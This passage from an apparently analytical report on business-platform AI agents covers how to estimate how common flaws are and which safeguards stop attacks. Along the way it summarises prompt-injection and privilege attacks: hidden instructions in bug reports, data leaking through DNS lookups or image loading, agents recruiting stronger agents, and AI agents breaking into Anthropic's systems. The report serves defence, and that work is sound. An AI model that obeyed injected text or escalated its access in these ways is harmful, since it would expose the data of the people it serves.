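Two random audits that both found a flaw would therefore be consistent with any share from 16% to 100%. IBM's tests don't establish even the 16% minimum, because the products weren't a random sample. The team tests products regularly and chose to write about these two, and a test that finds a flaw makes a better paper. Neither product was a business platform, although the agent-building service resembled tools that such platforms offer. The tests are better evidence that commercial development and review had not kept familiar kinds of mistakes out of these two products.

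Audits that find nothing are informative too. If n random audits find no flaw, the highest plausible share is the one that would give a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Thirty audits that found no flaw would put the share below about 10%, and 300 would put it below about 1%. (This formula places the whole 5% chance of error at one end of the range, which would make the lower limit 22% for flaws found in two out of two audits.) Measuring a common flaw well also takes many audits. If 20 of 100 audits found it, the 95% range would be 13% to 29%.

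The main weakness of audits is that they take a lot of skilled work and need permission, which companies with something to hide may refuse. A vendor could draw a random sample of its own customers, but because they share its code, the audits would mostly measure the customers' settings. Auditors also miss some flaws. If they catch only three-quarters of all flaws, 30 clean audits put the upper limit at about 13% instead of 10%.

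### Overlap between two teams

One way to estimate how many flaws auditors miss is to have two teams search the same product separately. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, suggested using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of frogs in a pond. They catch, mark and release some frogs, then check how many in a later catch are marked. In software, the flaws that both teams find correspond to the marked frogs in the later catch.

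Suppose Team A finds 12 flaws, Team B finds 10, and 4 of these are the same. Team B has found a third of Team A's flaws. If it has also found a third of all the flaws, its 10 must be a third of the total:

N = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Together the teams have found 18 different flaws, so about 12 remain. Geer recommends a slightly different formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

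N = (13 × 11) / 5 − 1 = 27.6

Chance affects the estimate more than the choice of formula does. With only four flaws in common, a rough 95% range for the total runs from 18, the number already found, to about 41.

The method assumes that the product doesn't change between searches, that the teams work independently, and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In real software, some flaws are much easier to find than others. In this invented example, the teams get the same counts as before, but the product has 114 flaws.

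| | Flaws that exist | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 14 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Hard to find | 100 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 114 | 12 | 10 | 4 |

All the overlap comes from the easy flaws, so each team looks more thorough than it is. The formula still gives an estimate of 30, about a quarter of the true number.

One remedy, which Geer takes from a 1993 study of design reviews, is to estimate easy and hard flaws separately. This works only if reviewers have found some of the same flaws in each group. Here the teams have no hard flaws in common, so the simple formula would divide by zero. Geer's version gives an estimate of 19 hard flaws instead of 100.

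The estimate can also be too high. This happens if Team A examines only the agents and Team B only the connectors, because they will find few of the same flaws however thorough they are.

A recent experiment provides a way to check the formula against a known total. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight AI agents 265 tasks, each built around a known vulnerability in a past code change to widely used software such as Firefox. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol found 202 of the vulnerabilities, its older GPT-5.6 sol found 148, and both found 144. The formula gives:

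N = (202 × 148) / 144 ≈ 208

The two models had already found 206 between them, so the estimate implies that about two were left. In fact there were 59.

Two models from one company may well miss similar vulnerabilities, but all eight agents, which ran models from five companies, also missed the same 23. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues caution that strict grading criteria or errors by the AI judge might explain some of the 23.

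The vulnerabilities the agents missed most often resemble BodySnatcher in some ways. On average, the agents found 73% of memory errors but only 52% of logic errors. They found 70% of the vulnerabilities that involved a single file and fewer than 40% of those that involved five or more. BodySnatcher was a logic flaw that depended on several components, so two teams might both have missed it, and the overlap between their other finds would not have revealed it. The experiment didn't include business platforms, though, so the exact percentages may not apply to them.

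Using two teams can also improve an audit of many companies. Suppose both teams examine the same 100 randomly chosen deployments. Team A finds a serious flaw in 12 and Team B in 10, including 4 where both teams found one. Together they have confirmed flaws in 18% of deployments, but the formula gives an estimate of 30%. That estimate is probably too low, for the reason already given, but it is likely to be closer to the true rate than 18% is.

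### Duplicate reports

Overlap also arises without planning, when several people report the same flaw to a vendor. Researchers have long wanted to know how often this happens, partly because a government that secretly keeps a flaw for its own use risks someone else finding it. *Taking Stock*, a 2017 Harvard study, reported that there was little academic work on the question. Flashpoint, a security intelligence company, cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the vendor doesn't know about) would become known to others within a year.

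Recent figures are much higher. In a mailing list post, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. On the same list, greg k-h (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within a few days of each other. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, 2026).

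RAND's figure and Bagnall's measure different things, and Bagnall's is a rough impression of one project. Still, a rise from about 6% to a third would greatly lower a capture-recapture estimate. If Team B finds 10 flaws, the estimated total is about 170 if they include 6% of Team A's flaws, but 30 if they include a third. Taken at face value, the recent rates would mean fewer flaws are left than people thought.

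If Torvalds's explanation is right, though, people who use the same AI models in the same way will find the same flaws however many others exist. But repeated scans by the same model don't find exactly the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test on 95 catalogued flaws, one scan found on average 68% of the flaws that four scans by the same model found. Four scans by four different models found 68 flaws, slightly more than the 65 found by four scans with the best single model.

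Duplicate reports also can't be used to estimate flaws that most people's tools can't find. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three publicly available models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Claude Mythos, a more powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. The public models found three, one and none of them. Researchers using only those models could have reported mostly the same flaws as one another and still missed at least half of the six.

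Platform vendors could improve on these rough impressions because they receive the reports. If a vendor published what share of the reports it receives are duplicates, and which tools the finders used, outsiders could roughly estimate how many unreported flaws remain in its code.

### Multiplying shares

The methods so far require access to the systems or to bug reports. An estimate can also start from what is already known and break the question into parts:

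share of organisations exposed = share that use the platform × share of those with active agents × share of those with the flaw × share of those where an attacker can reach it

Each share after the first applies only to the organisations left after the previous step. The table shows a low and a high case for large organisations, both calculated entirely from invented inputs.

| Input | Low case | High case | High ÷ low |
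|---|---|---|---|
| Use the platform | 60% | 90% | 1.5 |
| Have active agents, if they use it | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Have the flaw, if agents are active | 2% | 40% | 20 |
| An attacker can reach it, if present | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Exposed organisations | 0.024% | 10.8% | 450 |

Out of 10,000 large organisations, the low case gives about two and the high case 1,080. Uncertainty about the share with the flaw contributes most to this range. Learning the exact share that use the platform would reduce the gap between the cases only from 450-fold to 300-fold. Narrowing the share with the flaw to between 10% and 20% would reduce it to 45-fold. More surveys of how many companies have adopted agents would therefore help less than a modest number of good audits.

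The two extremes are also less likely than they look, because each requires all four inputs to be at the same end of their ranges. A more realistic method would be to draw each input at random from its range, repeat this thousands of times, and see where most of the results fall. The resulting range would be narrower but would still depend on the invented inputs.

The method's main weakness is that people often multiply shares from separate surveys as if they were unrelated. Suppose half of all companies with agents are careful and half are careless. Among the careful ones, 5% have the flaw, and an attacker can reach it in 10% of those cases. Among the careless ones, the shares are 35% and 50%. Multiplying the averages gives 20% × 30%, or 6%. The correct answer is:

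½ × 5% × 10% + ½ × 35% × 50% = 9%

The shortcut understates exposure by a third, because the companies most likely to have the flaw are also the most likely to leave it where attackers can reach it. That overlap is plausible for business platforms, where the same neglect can leave an agent with too many permissions and an old interface switched on.

### Scans and configuration data

The two inputs with the widest ranges, whether a flaw is present and whether an attacker can reach it, depend on how each company has set up its platform. Researchers can examine that setup from outside, by scanning the internet, or from inside, by reading the settings.

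A scan can cover far more companies than an audit. It might find a company's login page, a chat agent on its public website, or an interface that responds without a login. But the connectors and permissions that determine how much harm an agent can do are usually invisible from outside. In the ForcedLeak attack, for example, a scanner could have found the public sales form but could not have shown whether an agent read the submissions or which customer records that agent could open.

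Scans can also miss the agents themselves. The agent-building service that IBM tested gave each published agent a randomly generated public address. A scanner would be unlikely to guess that address, but anyone who obtained it could contact the agent. A count based on scanning would therefore be a minimum for agents of this kind.

Checking whether an interface gives out data is also difficult, because the check may retrieve somebody's records. The queries that ServiceNow customers saw in June 2026 looked like an attack, though ServiceNow later attributed them to researchers. A careful scan stops before retrieving any records, so it can show that an interface responds but not whether it exposes anything important.

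Security firms can see much more because their customers let them read the platform's settings. AppOmni used such data to report that nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers ran the applications affected by BodySnatcher. A firm with the same access could also count the agents that have administrator roles, or the connectors that nobody has used for months.

A security firm's customers may not be typical of all companies. Suppose a firm checks 400 customers and finds an agent with excessive permissions at 60 of them, or 15%. Sampling error is only about 3.5 percentage points either way. But if the firm's customers make up a tenth of the market, the overall figure also depends on the other nine tenths. It is 28.5% if the share among those companies is 30%, and 6% if their share is 5%. Either could be true, because companies that buy security software may take more care than others, or they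 may buy it because they have more agents and more problems.

A platform vendor could avoid this problem, because it can check the settings of every customer it hosts. It could publish the share of customers with a given unsafe setting without naming any of them. This would cover misconfigurations well, but not flaws in the vendor's own code that it doesn't know about.

### More finds after Project Glasswing

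Vendors now use AI to look for unreported flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines what happened to public vulnerability records afterwards.

Mosk compared 13 of these organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic itself, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic doesn't allow to use its models. The comparison measures how much more disclosures grew in the first group than in the second from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. This removes any change that affected both groups equally. The difference was 0.784 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to growth of about 120%, or roughly 36 extra disclosures per organisation per month.

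The estimate depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the increase was only about 40% and less certain. However, that comparison had to stop in May because some of those firms might also have gained access after that.

Mosk's other results suggest that the totals rose mostly because these organisations had become better at searching for flaws, not because their software had become much less secure. Their own staff found about 32 flaws per organisation per month, up from about 4. Disclosures of flaws present in an unusually large number of product versions rose by about 80%, and many of those flaws had probably been in the code for a long time. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell.

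The number of finds depends on both the number of flaws and the share that searchers catch:

flaws found = flaws that exist × share found

Before the launch, the average Glasswing organisation disclosed about 29 flaws a month. Suppose it had 1,000 flaws in its code and found 2.9% of them each month. An increase to 65 could mean that it now finds 6.5% of the same 1,000, or that it still finds 2.9% but now has more than 2,200. Either explanation would produce the same count. Mosk also notes that the study measures disclosed vulnerabilities "rather than the underlying stock of flaws".

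Disclosures can also lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which were still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 organisations.

The project also affected other companies, because outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing organisations' code began to look elsewhere. They reported 57% fewer flaws in that code and roughly 2.5 times as many to other vendors. ServiceNow, Salesforce, SAP and Workday were not among the 13, although Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in June without naming them. ServiceNow's ten disclosures between July and September 2026 could reflect weaker code, better searching by ServiceNow, or outside researchers looking for new targets, so it would be a mistake to treat them as evidence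 that the platform had become less secure.

Better searching also changes the estimates of what remains. Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, illustrate this with invented numbers and another method from biology, in which researchers remove what they catch and see how much the next catch shrinks. If one search finds 80 flaws and a second search with equal effort finds 60 more, the estimated total is:

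80² / (80 − 60) = 320

If an AI system finds 800 flaws and then 720 more in the same software, the estimate is 8,000. The software hasn't changed, so the first estimate must have covered only the flaws that the earlier method could find. The estimate is also very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the second AI search had found 760 flaws instead of 720, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000. Aggarwal and Singh work for HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, and they conclude that software has always had a great many flaws. Their example shows how that could be true, but it isn't evidence that it is, because the numbers are invented.

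### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security company founded a few months earlier by four former employees of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's disclosure programme, which authorises outsiders to test the systems and report what they find. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other vendors' sales, HR and IT software and reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

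Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had gained access to a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems, but said that customers' conversations, Anthropic's source code and its models were never exposed. The company said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had shut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026).

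The companies also describe the effort differently. Cathedral stresses that its agents needed less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and turned to the business software only after giving up. Both companies have an interest in their version. Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, and an impressive break-in helps it sell its services, while Anthropic would like the incident to look minor.

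Even by Anthropic's account, business software was the easier way into a company that knows a lot about AI-run attacks. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to company systems was already an enormous problem for everyone.

The test is weak evidence of prevalence, though, because it is one success at one company that Cathedral chose. Even if Cathedral had picked Anthropic at random, the 95% lower limit for one out of one would be only 2.5%. Nobody has named the vendors or described the flaws, so it is unclear how many companies were exposed. A fault in a vendor's code might have exposed thousands of other customers, while an unsafe setting might have exposed only Anthropic. The AI agents in this case belonged to the people searching for flaws, and the published accounts don't say that the flaws themselves involved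 embedded agents.

### Why an attack success rate isn't a prevalence

Benchmark percentages are easy to misread. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) found that a system using GPT-5.5 could exploit 201 of 209 known memory flaws, or 96%. Every program in that test had a flaw, so the result doesn't mean that 96% of software is open to attack. For another part of the study, Heldt and colleagues chose software in areas they knew well, and they state that it was not a random sample.

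The share of deployments where an attack would work is the share that have the flaw multiplied by the success rate. At a 96% success rate, that is just under 1% of deployments if 1% have the flaw, and about 29% if 30% have it. The benchmark result is consistent with both, so it can't show how common the flaw is. The same is true of DeputyBench, whose tasks Zhao and Lin chose partly because models found them difficult.

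Benchmarks can still improve an estimate of prevalence by showing how many flaws a scanner misses. Suppose an AI scanner flags 100 of 1,000 randomly chosen deployments. In tests it catches 75% of real flaws, and it wrongly flags 5% of deployments that have none. The true share is then:

(10% − 5%) / (75% − 5%) ≈ 7%

About 71 deployments have a flaw. The scanner catches roughly 54 of them, misses 17, and raises about 46 false alarms.

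In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the best agents caught about three-quarters of the known vulnerabilities, which gives the first of those two rates for code review. The experiment doesn't give the false-alarm rate, because nobody checked all the problems the agents reported. When the agents reviewed code in which the known vulnerability had been repaired, they still reported at least one problem between 60% and 97% of the time, depending on the model, but some of those problems may be real. The false-alarm rate makes a large difference to the estimate. If the scanner in the example wrongly flagged 10% of sound deployments instead of 5%, it would flag about 100 out of 1,000 deployments even if none of them had a flaw.

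## Which safeguards break these attacks, and who can apply them

A company can protect itself without knowing how common these flaws are. An attack through an agent usually takes several steps. The platform has to accept the attacker or the attacker's text, an agent has to run with enough permissions, somebody may have to confirm the action, and stolen data has to leave the system. Blocking one step stops the attack unless the attacker can skip that step, as the Drift thieves did by using stolen tokens without going through the agent.

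### Proving who is asking

In BodySnatcher, an attacker needed only an email address to impersonate an employee. AppOmni argues that the attack would have failed if ServiceNow had required a second identity check, such as a code from an authenticator app, when linking accounts. This check adds one step when an employee links a chat account.

Customers can add this check themselves, but they must both change the account-linking setting and make sure the script that links the accounts issues the challenge and verifies the answer. An administrator who changes only the setting may wrongly think the company is protected. Customers can't make that mistake if the vendor builds the check in and turns it on by default.

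ServiceNow had also given every customer the same secret for the new chat providers, a flaw only ServiceNow could fix. Giving each customer a separate secret requires nothing extra from users and limits a leak to one customer, unless someone keeps all the secrets in one place, as Salesloft did with the tokens of Drift's customers.

### Choosing and calling an agent

ServiceNow's AI Control Tower lets customers require a designated employee to approve each new agent before it goes live, but an administrator has to turn this requirement on. It also flags active agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days, so that the customer can switch them off.

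Review delays new agents, and the reviewer has to understand what an agent's tools can do, which may not be clear from their names. Removing dormant agents is less of a burden, although an agent that prepares annual tax forms would look dormant for most of the year. Customers have to do most of this work because they know which agents they need, but the vendor decides whether an example agent is switched on by default.

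The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends the stricter rule that organisations keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. It also recommends requiring approval, an expiry time and a record when one agent delegates authority to another. ServiceNow's default grouping of agents did not work that way, and in Costello's tests it let a weak agent recruit a stronger one.

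### Deciding what the agent may do

Limiting an agent to the permissions of the user making the request prevents the confused deputy problem but not prompt injection. It also wouldn't have stopped BodySnatcher, because the platform treated the attacker as an administrator. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything the user couldn't.

A company can go further and issue a credential for one task only. Resetting an employee's permissions before every task would be impractical, but *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do this for agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when it assigns the work. An agent ordering a laptop would never receive a credential for pay records, so an attacker couldn't trick it into misusing one.

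*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which such limits can apply. For an agent that pays invoices, they would cover:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the payment tool
- which account and amount the agent may enter
- how much of the supplier's record the model gets back
- what authority a helper agent receives

The developer toolkits that Mellafe Zuvic examined control the first level but leave the account and amount to the developer.

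It is hard to predict which permissions an agent will need for a task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) explains that broad permissions help the agent finish, but also leave it with unneeded access that an attacker can use through an injected instruction. It proposes that the planner consider how much extra authority each option requires, and that separate software make the agent give up permissions it no longer needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that two plans for the same task can need very different access. For example, an agent checking whether a laptop is in stock could search the whole inventory or call a function that returns one number.

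Short-lived credentials offer limited protection against a fast thief. The Drift attackers needed only minutes to copy Cloudflare's support cases, so a token that expired after an hour would not have stopped them. If they were still inside Drift's systems, they could also have taken the next token. Permissions that ruled out bulk exports would have been a bigger obstacle, as would accepting the token only from approved network addresses, as Okta did. Customers set these limits, but the supplier has to design a product that works within them.

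### Confirming an action

Human approval is a weak safeguard on its own, partly because the person approving may be the attacker. In the BodySnatcher attack, the agent asked for confirmation before creating the account and again before making it an administrator, and Costello gave the same short reply both times.

An honest approver may not see everything the agent sees. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, tested a bug-fixing assistant by hiding instructions in bug reports. The assistant's developers had argued that a user who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but it is hard to see how users could consent to instructions that were invisible to them.

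People also stop reading confirmation requests when they get too many. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) counts this fatigue as a vulnerability in its own right and recommends that each request show the consequence of the action and a less intrusive alternative. When Salesforce made confirmation the default for its standard sensitive actions in August 2025, it warned customers that service agents would ask for confirmation more often. It left customers to add confirmation to the actions they had built themselves.

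An agent could also get approval for one action and then carry out another. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) ties each approval to an exact action, target and set of values, and allows it to be used only once. The agent never holds the credential for the system it is trying to change. In one test, 6,560 simultaneous attempts were made to use 82 approvals, and each approval worked exactly once. However, the tests ran on one machine with a simulated target. When He and Yu deliberately wrote a permissive policy, the system authorised an undesirable action that the policy allowed.

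Approval works better when it comes from a second person, outside the chat. The laptop order from the first example may still need a manager's approval in ServiceNow's older workflow, and an attacker who controlled only the employee's chat couldn't give that approval. These approvals take up managers' time, so a company would probably require them only for payments, permission changes and other actions that are hard to undo.

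### Sending data out

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses 11 real attacks on agents. In all of them, information could flow where it shouldn't. One involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown domains. Its developers had mistakenly exempted one command that could leak data through a DNS lookup, as in SalesBleed. A list of permitted or forbidden routes fails if its makers overlook a way for data to leak.

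With information-flow control, software labels each item of data with its source and how confidential it is, and whatever the agent produces from that item keeps the label. If an agent has read a customer's account, the platform could refuse to load an outside image in its reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a "modest loss in utility" for such a system on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks and attacks. But a language model mixes everything it reads, so once it has read one confidential record, the software may have to treat all its later output as confidential, including an email that the user wanted to send.

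Vendors control how an agent's replies appear on screen, so they have to block features that can leak data, such as automatic image loading, though this makes replies plainer. Customers decide whether an agent can send messages outside the company. Any limit on recipients also has to be built into the agent's credential. If a company authorises an agent to send a report to one auditor but the agent's email credential works for any address, an injected instruction can add another recipient.

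A simpler option is to keep the agent that reads outsiders' text away from powerful tools. A company could have one agent read sales leads and pass on only fixed fields, such as budget and number of employees, to another agent that can open customer accounts. The second agent would miss the nuance of what the potential customer wrote.

### Checks outside the model, and the tasks they cost

Because companies can't rely on a model to ignore hostile text, several research teams have put checks in the software around it. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts by listing every tool that can change something or send data out, and marking the values that could cause harm, such as the account number in a payment. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and other trusted information. It decides which sources each marked value may come from, such as the request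 itself, an authenticated sender the user named, or a protected record. When the agent tries to make the payment, ordinary code looks for the account number in the permitted sources and blocks the payment if the number isn't there.

This would stop a stranger's invoice from redirecting a payment meant for the account on record, however persuasive its wording. It wouldn't help if the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a supplier's emails and a criminal had taken over that supplier's mailbox.

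Ma, Xiao and colleagues tested the design on AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 49.6% of the time without a defence and 0.3% with ROPE. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Defence | How it restricts the agent | Tasks completed | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No restriction | 46.7% | None |
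| ROPE | Checks where sensitive values came from | 36.7% | 10.0 |
| DRIFT | Compares actions with a sequence expected from the request | 18.3% | 28.4 |
| PFI | Limits the influence of untrusted data | 15.0% | 31.7 |
| Progent | Writes rules that allow or deny tool calls | 6.7% | 40.0 |

The agent therefore completed about a fifth fewer tasks with ROPE than with no defense, and about six-sevenths fewer with Progent. The team that designed ROPE produced these results, using an old, small model.

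*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, compared ten defences using attacks that adapt to the defence. Text filters did badly. One, PIGuard, blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones, and it reduced the number of completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model. CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a program and tracks the source of every value, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

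Progent lost at most 7 points in that comparison, versus 40 in the table. The main results came from AgentDojo, whose tasks are less open-ended, and the two studies may have configured Progent differently. A company can't assume that a small loss on one benchmark will stay small when employees make vaguer requests.

The benefit also depends on the model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence, yet DRIFT reduced the share of tasks completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. That is a large loss for protection against an attack that rarely works, though a determined attacker wouldn't use the standard one.

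Many of these defences rely on the agent's own model to write the rules, which is another problem when the model is cheap. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested this with 15 openly available models, most of them small. With Progent, the rules let attacks through on 14 of the models, and with DRIFT they did so on 11. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts.

CapLite instead takes its rules from the tools' definitions. The agent must commit to its changes before it reads any tool's results, and the user's request must state whom and what each change affects. Under attack, agents completed 29.0% of tasks with CapLite and 27.2% with CaMeL, and CapLite processed only 18% as much text as CaMeL. Small models would probably have failed many of the tasks anyway, but requiring these details in the request also blocks ordinary requests such as "pay the bill in this file", because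 the account number is in the file, not the request.

Only the vendor can put such a check inside an embedded agent, because the vendor's software passes the model's decisions to the tools. Customers can add one to agents they build with their own frameworks. But ROPE wouldn't prevent the premature reads that Zhao and Lin measured, because it lets the agent read anything its permissions allow. It also doesn't cover harm caused by the agent's reply, which was one of the ways data escaped in SalesBleed.

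### What would have stopped the three incidents

| Safeguard | ServiceNow flaw | SalesBleed | Drift theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second identity check when linking accounts | Yes | No | No |
| Separate secret for each customer | Yes, unless that secret leaked | No | No, the tokens were already separate |
| Agent limited to the asker's rights | No | Probably not | No |
| Narrower tools and permissions | Yes, if no agent could edit user accounts | Yes, for data the agent couldn't open | Partly, by preventing bulk exports |
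| Human approval | No | Only for the Slack posts | No |
| Check on each action outside the model | No | Not for data leaving in a reply | No |
| Full control of outgoing data | No | Yes, for the data theft | No |
| Credential that works only from approved network addresses | Possibly | No | Yes |

Narrower tools and permissions are the only safeguard that would clearly have helped in all three cases. Checks like ROPE's can't replace a sound login because they treat the user's request as trustworthy. They would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, in which the platform accepted the attacker's request as an administrator's.

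### What official guidance asks for

The six agencies recommend many of these measures. They want agents to have only the permissions each task needs, credentials that expire when the job is done, and a fresh permission check on every request. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies refer readers to two widely used sources. One is the zero trust architecture of NIST, the US standards agency, which grants no automatic trust to requests from inside a network. The other is the 2026 list of top risks for agentic applications from OWASP, a software security organisation.

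Vendors' defaults meet some of these recommendations. New Salesforce agents start without permissions, and ServiceNow's agents run with the rights of the user who asks. But without role masking, a ServiceNow agent working for an administrator has far more access than most tasks need, and Copilot Studio's default settings let agents run on their makers' logins.

The largest gap between official advice and the products on sale is in the tasks agents are meant to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Vendors sell agents for customer records, staff services and IT support, including some that reset passwords. A company that followed the advice literally would not use many of these agents.

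### Who is responsible

Vendors tend to emphasise customers' settings. Salesforce describes security as a shared responsibility, and ServiceNow said that one agent recruiting another was intended behaviour. Their position has some merit, because a vendor can't know which of a customer's records are sensitive or which employees should see them.

Some researchers agree with the vendors in particular cases. *Your customer portal may be readable by strangers* (Heaton, 2026) describes a campaign in which someone spent about 17 months reading data from Salesforce and ServiceNow portals that companies had left open to guests. Nitay Bachrach of Reco, the security firm that found the campaign, said this was "not a platform vulnerability".

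The opposing argument is that customers usually inherit default settings rather than choose them. With BodySnatcher, ServiceNow could have protected every customer by changing the account-linking default once, whereas leaving the change to customers required thousands of administrators to notice the problem.

It is reasonable to hold the vendor mostly responsible when a customer who installed the product and changed nothing would be exposed to attack, even if a safer setting was available. BodySnatcher and ServiceNow's automatic grouping of agents both exposed customers in this way. An administrator who gives an agent a powerful account against the vendor's advice is responsible for that choice.

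The test works less well when a third company is involved. The Drift theft didn't depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, but Salesforce could still disable Drift's connection for everyone. It did so by 27 August 2025, and disabled all of Salesloft's other integrations a day later. By then Salesloft had already cut Drift's connections to Salesforce, so Salesforce acted too late to prevent the theft.
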